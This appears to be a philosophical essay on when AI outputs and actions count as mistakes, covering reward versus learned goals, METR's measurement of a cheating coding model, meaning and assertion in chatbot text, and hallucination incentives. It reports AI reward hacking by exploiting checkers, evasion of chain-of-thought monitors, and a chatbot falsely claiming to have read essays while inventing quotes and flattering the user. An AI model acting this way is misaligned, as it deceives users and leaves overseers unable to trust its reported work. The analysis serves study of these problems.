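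It doesn't follow that these models want reward. A model can recognise a test and still want to do the task honestly. A model that cheats may want the check to pass, the user to be satisfied, or the job to be over, and it may have no view about updates to its weights. Turner's definition depends on how a model would choose between reward without the task and the task without reward. Sol's cheating resembles choosing reward without the task, but METR's post doesn't describe offering Sol the alternative, a properly solved problem that the check would reject. The evidence supports the claim that some models sometimes aim to pass the check much better than the claim that models aim at reward.

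Developers could make such evidence harder to get by lowering the reward whenever a model wrote about cheating. By Turner's account of reward, this would strengthen whatever produced answers without such writing, which might be honest work or cheating that the model doesn't mention. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against the chain of thought. It adds that it might worry more about future models that misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. According to the card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was already better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. If a model may be hiding its cheating, a record with no visible cheating is weak evidence about its learned goal.

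### Which standard is the real one?

Reward is a strong candidate for the standard of success because it shaped the agent's weights. But the record of rewards alone doesn't make running past a coin a failure. Suppose one program had given 10 points for touching the coin and another had given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In the original training levels, both would have given the same rewards at the same moments and so produced the same agent.

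Millikan's treatment of the frog suggests a reply. Frogs survived because what they caught was food, not because it was dark. Likewise, the game gave points because the character touched the coin, never because it reached the wall. On this view the agent is supposed to get the coin, and running past it is an error. The reply works well for CoinRun, but few people will like what it implies about the coding model. Passing the check triggered the reward, so an exploit that passes the check counts as a success. One could say instead that checks usually passed in training because the program worked, just as images were usually labeled "panda" because they showed a panda. That makes the exploit an error, but only if exploits were rare in training. If the model had earned much of its reward by exploiting the checker, training would have selected for exploits, and they would still count as successes.

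By the standard of the designers' intention, the agent should have taken the coin and the model should have solved the problem, and most people would agree. But this standard is a deployment function, so it depends on what people want from the system, and sometimes they haven't wanted anything definite. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They count this as misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems, and the training task gave nobody a reason to decide between the two.

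A sentence in the instructions can also change an intention. Suppose a company uses a model to find weaknesses in its marking system and tells it to extract the expected answers if it can. Extracting them is then the task, even though the model has the same weights and may take exactly the same steps as one that cheats. METR thinks the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Because permission can change both what a model does and whether it counts as cheating, a lower cheating rate under looser rules wouldn't by itself show that the model had become more honest.

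The learned goal is the only one of these standards that helps to predict what the system will do next. Someone who knows only that the coin earned 10 points will wrongly expect the agent to stop for it. The learned goal also stays the same when the graders or users change, and the agent can fail to achieve it, as when an agent whose goal is to move right falls into lava. But if the learned goal were the only standard, "misgeneralisation" would be the wrong word, because an agent that goes right in every new level has applied its goal perfectly. When the actor and the critic differ, there may be no fact about which of them has the system's goal.

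Langosco and colleagues compare the agent to humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who care more about food and love. A couple who decide against having children have not failed at anything they were trying to do, even if some of their organs never perform a function that selection gave them. The same distinction between functions and goals applies to the CoinRun agent. Training gave the policy the function of getting coins, and the policy doesn't perform that function when the coin is moved. If the agent has a goal, it is to go right, and by that standard the agent succeeds when it runs past the coin.

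Butlin would disagree, since he thinks the goal of a system trained this way is greater reward. On his view, the agent was trying to get the coin's reward and made a mistake. But the agent goes past coins it could easily reach and shows no sign of looking for them, which is hard to reconcile with his view. He could reply that the learning process determines the goal, whatever the agent now steers towards. But a goal of that kind works much like an etiological function, because it specifies what the agent is supposed to achieve rather than what it is trying to achieve.

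### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

METR's main measure of a model is its 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates how long people take on tasks that the model can complete half the time.

How a tester counts cheating can greatly change the horizon estimated from the same attempts. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeded on 30% of the tasks, so its horizon is probably below 16 hours. If the tester discards the four attempts with cheating, it succeeded on three out of six, and its horizon is about 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded on 70%, and its horizon is longer.

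METR's results for Sol differed far more than that:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks don't give reliable results anywhere near 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

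Each way of counting is reasonable for a different purpose. Treating cheating as failure measures how often Sol does the task in the way METR intended. Treating it as success measures how often Sol gets the checker to accept its work, which is close to what a reward based on the same checks would measure. Discarding the cheating attempts comes closest to measuring what Sol could do if it worked honestly, since it might have been able to solve the problems it cheated on. But discarding them is only sound if those tasks were no harder for Sol than other tasks of the same length, and a model may well cheat most when it is stuck.

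Even the usual rule depends on METR catching each exploit, because any it misses counts as an honest success. To judge Sol's abilities, METR relied instead on test scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend across models. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

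The time horizon is still not arbitrary, because once METR has settled what counts as completing a task, how often Sol does so is a matter of fact. The choice matters a great deal for Sol because it cheated on tasks that would otherwise have shown how far its abilities extend. It makes little difference for models that rarely cheat, which is why people could ignore it for so long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks and asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to score. The researchers judged none of the designs useful. A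 model can't pass this design task by finding the expected answer in hidden code, because there isn't one. It could still raise its score by learning what impresses the researchers, whether or not its evaluations were useful.

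## Whether a false sentence from a model is a mistake

METR had to decide what counted as completing a task before it could count Sol's successes. We make three claims when we call a chatbot's output "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a mistake, even though that verdict seems to need no such decision. The claims are that the sentence means something, that what it means is false, and that the model did something wrong in producing it.

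Whether a model's sentence is false and whether the model has made a mistake are separate questions. A novelist who asks for a story wants false sentences, and a model that supplies them has done nothing wrong. A model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has produced a true sentence, but anyone who relied on it would still have grounds for complaint. And if a model's outputs mean nothing, none of them is false, even if they mislead people.

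### Bats in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend that last possibility in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a sports bat. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the sports bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the other interpretation made better sense.

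They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of marks could mean anything, and conventions give it a particular meaning. But conventions vary. In Canada a boot is footwear, while in Britain it may also be the storage space at the back of a car, so something has to settle which variety of English a speaker is using. The speaker's intention settles this, and it needn't be conscious. It is enough that a thought about a flying mammal led Sita to say "bat".

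Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even these undemanding intentions. The software first splits text into tokens that its designers chose for efficient processing, and these often don't match units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same vector whichever sense the writer meant. Training then teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. When people read the output, they in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, but accept that people can learn truths from it.

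The point about vectors is weakened by what happens after "bat" enters the network. It enters as the same vector each time, but later layers change that vector according to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how this happens with "racket". Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences in a direction that helps predict "tennis" and "serve", and the vectors for others in a direction that helps predict "din" and "banging". They cite evidence that models generally do distinguish fine-grained word senses. So something inside the model can differ between the two uses of "bat", whether or not it amounts to an intention.

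### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić also reject the claim that meaning requires an intention. Suppose someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. Although she didn't intend to use that word, her sentence is false rather than meaningless, and she would lose the point in a quiz. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". A nurse who then tests a patient at four has followed the message as written.

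Their explanation draws on research into how people produce speech. A concept activates several related words in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the speaker says the most active one, which may be the wrong one. On their account, the speaker has used whichever word was selected from that dictionary, with its ordinary meaning.

This explains Sita's case too. She selected the word for the animal, so she said something false. Because her intention and the selected word agree, her case can't show which of them determines what a speaker says. In the "rats" case they differ, and the word determines it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that only someone who usually means what she says can make a slip. But that is a much weaker requirement than an intention behind each word, and they would need a separate argument for it.

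Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs we can interpret as moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. Playing chess in Katsafanas's strict sense requires aiming at checkmate, but the comparison doesn't depend on that sense, because a move can be illegal even if whatever made it wasn't trying to win.

Pronouns are a harder case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Without an intention, they argue, nothing settles what the sentence says. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language settle what pronouns refer to. People who hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" tend to think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even when it is obvious that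 the speaker meant Thatcher. This is good evidence that a rule can override an intention, but the rules seem to allow several readings of the sentence about the red glasses, so something else has to select one. Some of a model's sentences may therefore have no definite truth value, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is not one of them, since it contains no pronouns.

### Where a model gets its names

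If a random letter generator produced "Kripke was a philosopher", the sentence would not be about Kripke. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the names in a language model's output do refer, because they inherit their reference from the training text. He builds on Kripke's theory of names, in which parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the person even if everything she believes about him is wrong.

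Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a case adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved, and she repeats the claim to her teacher. Although she had not heard of Peano before reading the website, she has said something false about him, not something true about Gödel. If names in a model's output refer in the same way, a model that outputs Lucy's sentence has also output a falsehood about Peano.

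However, Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models can't borrow a reference because they can't intend to defer to anyone. Koch argues that reference doesn't depend on any intention that models might be unable to form. The aardvark example gives him some support, because it shows that a new intention can break the chain but not that every link needs an intention.

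Shared names raise another difficulty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a famous boxer is the main source of the name Muhammad in the training text, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer. Gareth Evans's philosophical theory of names handles this better. It distinguishes people who know the bearer of a name and keep its use tied to him from people who merely rely on that use. On this theory, two men called Muhammad are at the centre of two separate practices of using the same name. A model could only ever rely on such practices. When it copies the name from a customer's record, it continues the practice that the record belongs to, so the name refers to the customer and not the boxer.

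Millikan's theory of functions covers public language as well as internal states. People keep copying a form of words because it has served speakers and hearers often enough. Declarative sentences survive largely because they give hearers true beliefs. If they never did, hearers would stop believing them and speakers would have little reason to use them. On this view, a model's sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" fails to do what declarative sentences are for. This standard comes from the history of the sentence form and doesn't depend on what the model's internal states are supposed to track, so the sentence can be defective even if no part of the model is.

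Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a thought experiment that seems to count against all such historical theories. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its text would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They infer that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But Koch, Evans and Millikan can accept the whole story, because on their theories the same output would mean something different in that community, where the words have a different history. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks the weights alone determine what the words mean.

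A simpler reply is that a chatbot's sentences get their meaning from its designers, as a bank's form letter does. "You" in such a letter can refer to a customer the designers have never met. Stone and Stojnić object that designers of older systems worked out which words should express which data, while nobody planned a chatbot's sentences. The company does intend its chatbot to output English, which might settle whether "boot" means footwear, but it has no intention about which bat is in the window.

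### Do models assert anything?

Suppose the sentence about Sydney is meaningful and false. A person who asserted it would have broken a rule of conversation. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed in 2000 that the rule is to assert something only if one knows it. Someone who tells a friend "Your lottery ticket has lost", purely because the odds against it were a million to one, has done something wrong even if the ticket did lose. Williamson holds that this rule is constitutive of assertion, but a person who breaks it is still asserting, much as a tennis player who serves into the net is still playing tennis.

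Under this rule, a model that guesses a birthday correctly has still made a mistake, if it makes assertions at all. Many philosophers think that chatbots do. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker, since travellers learn the same thing in the same way from both.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots, unlike people, can't assert anything. When one person tells another something in the normal way, the speaker considers what the listener wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, and thinks that only something capable of it can assert. On Almotahari's account, respect in a joint activity has to be returned, because accepting it without returning it is free riding.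 So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, so they must lack it.

The argument may still depend on whether models have beliefs or intentions, though it is ingenious in seeming to avoid that question. A thermostat adjusts to what the people in a room want, and nobody takes a free ride by failing to respect it. Almotahari can reply that a thermostat doesn't deliberate, since he defines respect by what someone weighs up in deciding how to act. But then the argument applies to chatbots only if they don't deliberate either, or if a system that weighs up a user's wishes would be owed nothing for some other reason.

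Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They hold that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter for getting things wrong. Fine-tuning for accuracy may give a model's outputs this function, but they argue that current models can't be sanctioned in the relevant sense and so don't make assertions.

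If models don't assert, Williamson's rule doesn't apply to them, but their sentences can still be wrong. Almotahari suggests that a model might transmit knowledge as a reliable clock does. A clock that shows four o'clock at five is wrong, although it has asserted nothing and broken no rule of conversation. Someone else may have broken such a rule. For example, when a bank's form letter gives a customer the wrong balance, the bank has told him something false. It is less clear who has told a model's user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, since nobody at the company chose or checked that sentence.

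### The charge of indifference

*ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, makes the harsher criticism that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit, at least in the sense that it produces them without concern for truth. The paper takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues think "hallucination" is a misleading word because it suggests that the model is trying to perceive the world and sometimes fails, whereas in their view the same process produces both true and false answers.

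The charge is a good fit for a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, which Stone and Stojnić analyse at length. She gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help choose which to send to a literary agent. It hadn't retrieved the essays, but it called the first one "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

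But "indifference" can describe an attitude or just the lack of one. Frankfurt's bullshitter could care about the truth and doesn't. If a model has no attitudes, it is indifferent only in the way a thermometer is, and a thermometer can be very reliable. If it does have attitudes, we need evidence about what they are, and the fact that it picks likely words isn't such evidence.

Training isn't wholly indifferent to truth either. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting its text whether or not the text is true, but fine-tuning usually rewards accuracy to some extent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories. It also cites evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate. A defender of Hicks and colleagues can say that having this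 information isn't the same as caring about it. But indifference doesn't do much to explain why a model that has the information would still output the falsehood.

Such conversations can go wrong even when what the model says is true. Stone and Stojnić imagine a later system that can really judge prose and finds Guinzburg's essay stunning. They think the system would still be wrong to flatter her extravagantly, because the flattery would serve to keep her using the product.

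### Marking a guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a better explanation of why models guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Pre-training would lead a model to make some false statements even if the training text contained no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't read. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pre-trained to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly, and pre-training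 rewards accurate prediction.

This doesn't explain why models go on guessing after developers have tried to stop them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way people mark tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. Its average score for guessing is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

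At 30% confidence a guess earns 0.3 on average, and abstaining earns 0. However small *p* is, guessing is better unless *p* is zero.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the examiner chooses. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so answering is better only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. If *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a guess at 30% confidence scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, which seems to be a slip), and the same guess scores −1.8 on average.

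The marking scheme can change which of two models looks better. Suppose both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and are 30% confident on the rest. One abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, getting 12 right and 28 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guesser wins by 72 to 60. If each error also loses 1 point, the guesser loses by 44 to 60. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a decent answer containing some invented facts. They therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination would help much. They want the popular tests to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and to be marked accordingly.

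The marking schemes differ from both truth and Williamson's rule in how they treat a birthday guess at 30% confidence:

| Standard | The guess is right | The guess is wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, if the model doesn't know |
| Williamson's rule, if models assert | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule, if the model knows that it doesn't know |
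| Right-or-nothing marking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty marking with *t* = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Right-or-nothing marking rewards only true answers, but it gives a false answer the same score as no answer. Penalty marking differs from Williamson's rule because it gives a lucky guess full marks. It discourages guessing only by making the expected score for a guess lower than the score for no answer.

### From the marks to the model

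The calculation shows what a test-taker should do if it wants the highest score and knows how the examiner will mark, but not that any model wants the highest score. A published test score doesn't change a model's weights by itself. It can affect a model indirectly if developers keep whichever version does best on the tests or train on problems marked in the same way.

Human ratings may have the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a reward model trained on their judgements can score a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know". *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, also links hallucination to training that encourages models to answer when they are uncertain. In a chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice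 questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. This shows that later training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, but not that right-or-nothing marking was the cause.

If developers did train a model with right-or-nothing marks, it would keep guessing because some of its guesses were right. Each wrong guess would still fail to do what earned the reward. Similarly, a vervet's false alarm is still false although selection favoured monkeys that call too readily. So even for this model, "3 July" would be an error by the standard of its training, although the habit of guessing that produced it would be working as training shaped it. If raters rewarded confidence whether or not the answer was right, the model would be more like the chatbot that learned to flatter, because that part of its training wouldn't make its confident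 falsehoods errors.

Researchers could test how a model handles such standards by stating a threshold *t* in the instructions. They could ask the same questions with *t* at 0.5 and again at 0.9, and check whether the model abstains more often at 0.9 and makes fewer errors when it does answer. A model that passed could adjust its answers to a standard that somebody else had stated, but it might still go back to guessing birthdays once the instruction was gone.

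## What it takes to hold oneself to a standard

If a model abstains more often when its instructions require 90% confidence, its answers conform to the rule in the instructions. Conforming to a rule only takes behaviour that fits it. The Earth's orbit fits the law of gravity, but the Earth isn't following the law. Someone who follows a rule acts as she does partly because of the rule, and is ready to count her departures from it as mistakes.

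Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, divide the cases more finely. A driver who knows the speed limit and keeps to it follows a rule explicitly. English speakers follow a rule implicitly when they say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", since few could state the rule. The Earth merely behaves as if it followed a rule, so its rule-following is only apparent. They ask whether a language model is more like the English speaker or more like a dancing bee. Observing the model's behaviour won't settle this, because any record of behaviour fits many rules, as Kripke's example of quus showed.

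A bee's dance directs other bees to food, and evolution preserved it because it does this. On the selected-effects theory, then, a dance that sends them the wrong way has failed. But the bee doesn't hold itself to that standard, as a person does when she realises she has given a stranger wrong directions and runs after him to correct them.

### Learning a language without its rules

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who wrote about rules in the 1950s, saw that language can't start with explicit rules, because a child who had to understand the rules of English before speaking it would need another language to understand them in. He proposed a middle stage called pattern-governed behaviour. Adults who already know the rules reward the child for moving from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet", and correct her when she goes wrong. She comes to make such moves without knowing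 any rule. Later she learns to state the rules and to criticise herself and others by them.

Janović and Babič think that a chatbot's output is clearly pattern-governed, although a learning algorithm takes the place of the community that trains a child. Fine-tuning on human ratings makes the two cases more alike, because the raters are competent speakers who reward some answers and not others. It is still disputed whether a model ever takes the child's last step and criticises its own performance by the rule.

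### The shopper and the detective

A person who criticises her own performance can usually say why she acted as she did. A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe someone who can either buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. People are dying for lack of a doctor, which is a justifying reason to give. Someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes does the right thing, but his motivating reason doesn't justify it.

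A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, not just any cause of what they do. A loud bang may make a man spill his tea, but the bang isn't his reason for spilling it. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that a system trained on human feedback can't really justify its decisions, beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". That answer describes how training shaped the system, but doesn't identify any consideration that the system acted on.

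Elizabeth Anscombe used the practice of asking for reasons to define intentional action in her book *Intention* (1957). Frey (2023) quotes her view that intentional actions are those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* retells her main example, in which a man is moving his arm up and down. He is doing this to work a pump, and he is pumping to get water up to a house. The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people inside to bring about a change of regime. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that the man reasons in the opposite order to these answers, from the end back to the means. If the pump also squeaks, and he says he hadn't noticed, then "Why are you making that noise?" doesn't apply, and he isn't making it intentionally.

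Anscombe also described a kind of mistake that only a system with intentions can make. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list. If the shopper's list says butter and he has picked up margarine, he has to change what is in the basket instead of the list. Anscombe borrows a phrase from the ancient philosopher Theophrastus to say that the shopper's mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment.

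The example suggests a test for AI agents that write plans. Suppose a coding agent's plan includes "run the tests after every change", but the agent makes a change without running them. If it then runs the tests to match the list, it is using the list as the shopper does, but if it deletes the item instead, its list is more like the detective's. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, then carried on without doing so, and seems to have used its sentence in neither way.

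### Commitments that others can challenge

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's ideas into a theory of assertion. On his view, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment and has to justify it if challenged. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) points out that anyone committed to a figure's being rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal, even if she has not thought about it. It also gives the example of a sailor who sees a red sky in the morning, which entitles him to say that a storm is probable, though he may lose that entitlement if he notices that the barometer is rising. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

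A true assertion can still fail this standard, as it can fail Williamson's rule. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which studies text from language models, draws on Brandom to explain what is wrong with claiming more than one's evidence supports. A reader may take the overstatement as settled and build further conclusions on it, for which nobody holds the speaker accountable. Cappelen and Dever describe a related theory on which asserting a sentence commits the speaker to withdrawing it if it proves untrue.

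In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when people talk to a language model, the people do all the scorekeeping. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. On this view, a model's sentence can be wrong, but the mistake isn't the model's, because the model hasn't committed itself to anything. Fenoglio adds that a more capable model would only make this easier to forget.

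### Caring whether one is right

John Haugeland, an American philosopher, complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. His later work on science helps explain what he thought they lacked. A scientist who gets an impossible result has to check her instruments, then question her theory, and if nothing resolves the conflict, she must be prepared to give up the whole approach. Her measurements are about the world partly because she won't accept just any result.

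In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which computers do very well, from judgment, which requires treating one's own representations as answerable to the world. For example, a program may correctly average a patient's temperature readings even though one of them is 400°C. A nurse with judgment would discard that reading because she cares about the patient rather than the numbers.

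"Caring" may name a feeling or a way of acting. If it means refusing impossible results and looking for their causes, a program can do some of this, and a good one might do it better than a tired nurse. If it means a feeling, it is unclear why the feeling is necessary, since people check sums conscientiously without feeling much about them. Butterfill (2001) gives a better description in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*. He compares caring whether one's actions are reasonable to an honest person's concern for integrity, which affects how she pursues all her goals and isn't a separate goal like getting fed or paid. Caring of this kind is hard to detect in any single task, but nothing in the description restricts it to living things.

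### Does an agent need a reason to be one?

Constitutivists try to derive standards for action from what action is, as people derive standards for chess moves from the aim of checkmate. Korsgaard holds that a movement is fully someone's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, rather than from an impulse within her. To act as a whole, she has to choose her actions by principles she could will everyone to act on, and an action that fails this requirement is defective as an action.

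David Velleman proposes a different aim, which is to understand what one is doing. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, he thinks everything that counts as action involves a drive toward this understanding. For example, someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she came will usually stop until she remembers. On his view, an action is better, as an action, the more sense it makes to the person doing it.

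A pre-trained language model continues a character's lines in a way that makes sense of the character, and it does this for both characters in a dialogue. This may look like Velleman's aim of making oneself intelligible, but the model could be aiming to make the characters intelligible without aiming to make itself intelligible.

David Enoch's 2006 objection to constitutivism grants, for the sake of argument, that agency has a constitutive aim. He imagines a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks that aim, and who asks why he should be an agent at all. The best move in a chess game may be to advance a rook, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave. The rules of chess give her reasons only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks that the aim of agency likewise gives someone reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent, and that no fact about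 what agency is can supply that reason.

Korsgaard and others reply that nobody can opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess, because even choosing not to act is an action. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, objects that agency can be escapable even if escaping it takes an action. He can't leave his office without first doing something in it, but he can still leave. He notes that people escape agency every night by falling asleep, and that some escape it for good reasons, like a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades.

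Silverstein prefers a reply based on a distinction of Velleman's. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain an agent, and she will answer by weighing reasons. A shmagent who asks from outside isn't deliberating about what to do, so Silverstein thinks he isn't asking for reasons to act. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection* allows that a shmagent might ask the question intelligibly, but denies that constitutivists have to answer it. Objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, without some further red thing making them red. Likewise, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act without there being a reason to be an agent.

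This seems right, but constitutivists still have to explain how an aim gives anyone a reason. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, argues that they often only seem to explain this, by relying on the word "success". To succeed, in their sense, is just to get what one was aiming at, and it doesn't follow that one had any reason to aim at it. He also points out that we rarely form beliefs by trying to reach the truth, yet when we ask whether to believe something, we consider only whether it is true. A tendency towards truth doesn't explain why we consider only that, since wishful thinking influences our beliefs too. Singh proposes to understand constitutive aims as commitments rather than goals, which brings his view closer to Brandom's.

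Enoch's objection matters little if the question is only whether an action failed. A burglar can fail at a burglary he had every reason not to attempt. If an AI agent had a constitutive aim, its actions could likewise fail by that aim, whether or not it had a reason to pursue it. The objection matters more for holding oneself to a standard, because someone who does that treats the standard as giving her a reason to act differently.

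### Staying alive

Enactivists look for the source of standards in life itself. To stay in existence, a bacterium has to keep taking in food and repairing its membrane. According to Rafiee and Sutton, its encounters with the world can therefore go well or badly for it without anyone judging them. Sugar, for example, matters to the bacterium in a way that most of its surroundings don't.

The enactivist appeal to survival explains better than any rival view why a standard would belong to the system in the strict sense. It is less clear how survival could explain the standards that people hold themselves to. A mathematician who finds a gap in her proof has made a mistake even if nobody will ever notice and her job is safe. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others succeeds in what he set out to do by destroying himself. Enactivists can say that living things acquire further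 aims once they have bodies and companions to look after, but survival no longer determines what counts as achieving those aims.

### Searching ahead

On Butlin's much less demanding account, a system such as R-Max may count as acting for reasons because it searches ahead with a model of its environment. Suppose a delivery robot of this kind has to reach a lift. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the lift. Its model predicts that the left corridor leads there in 3 steps and the right one in 8, so it predicts totals of 7 and 2, and goes left. Then a camera shows it that someone has locked a door in the left corridor. The robot updates its model, predicts that going left won't reach the lift, and goes right at once. A robot that had stored only the average reward for each turning would go left again, and would switch only after some wasted trips.

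The planning robot turns right because of an internal state that represents a fact in favour of turning right. This resembles a motivating reason. Changing a single entry in the robot's model and seeing whether it still turns right could help show which consideration it acts on.

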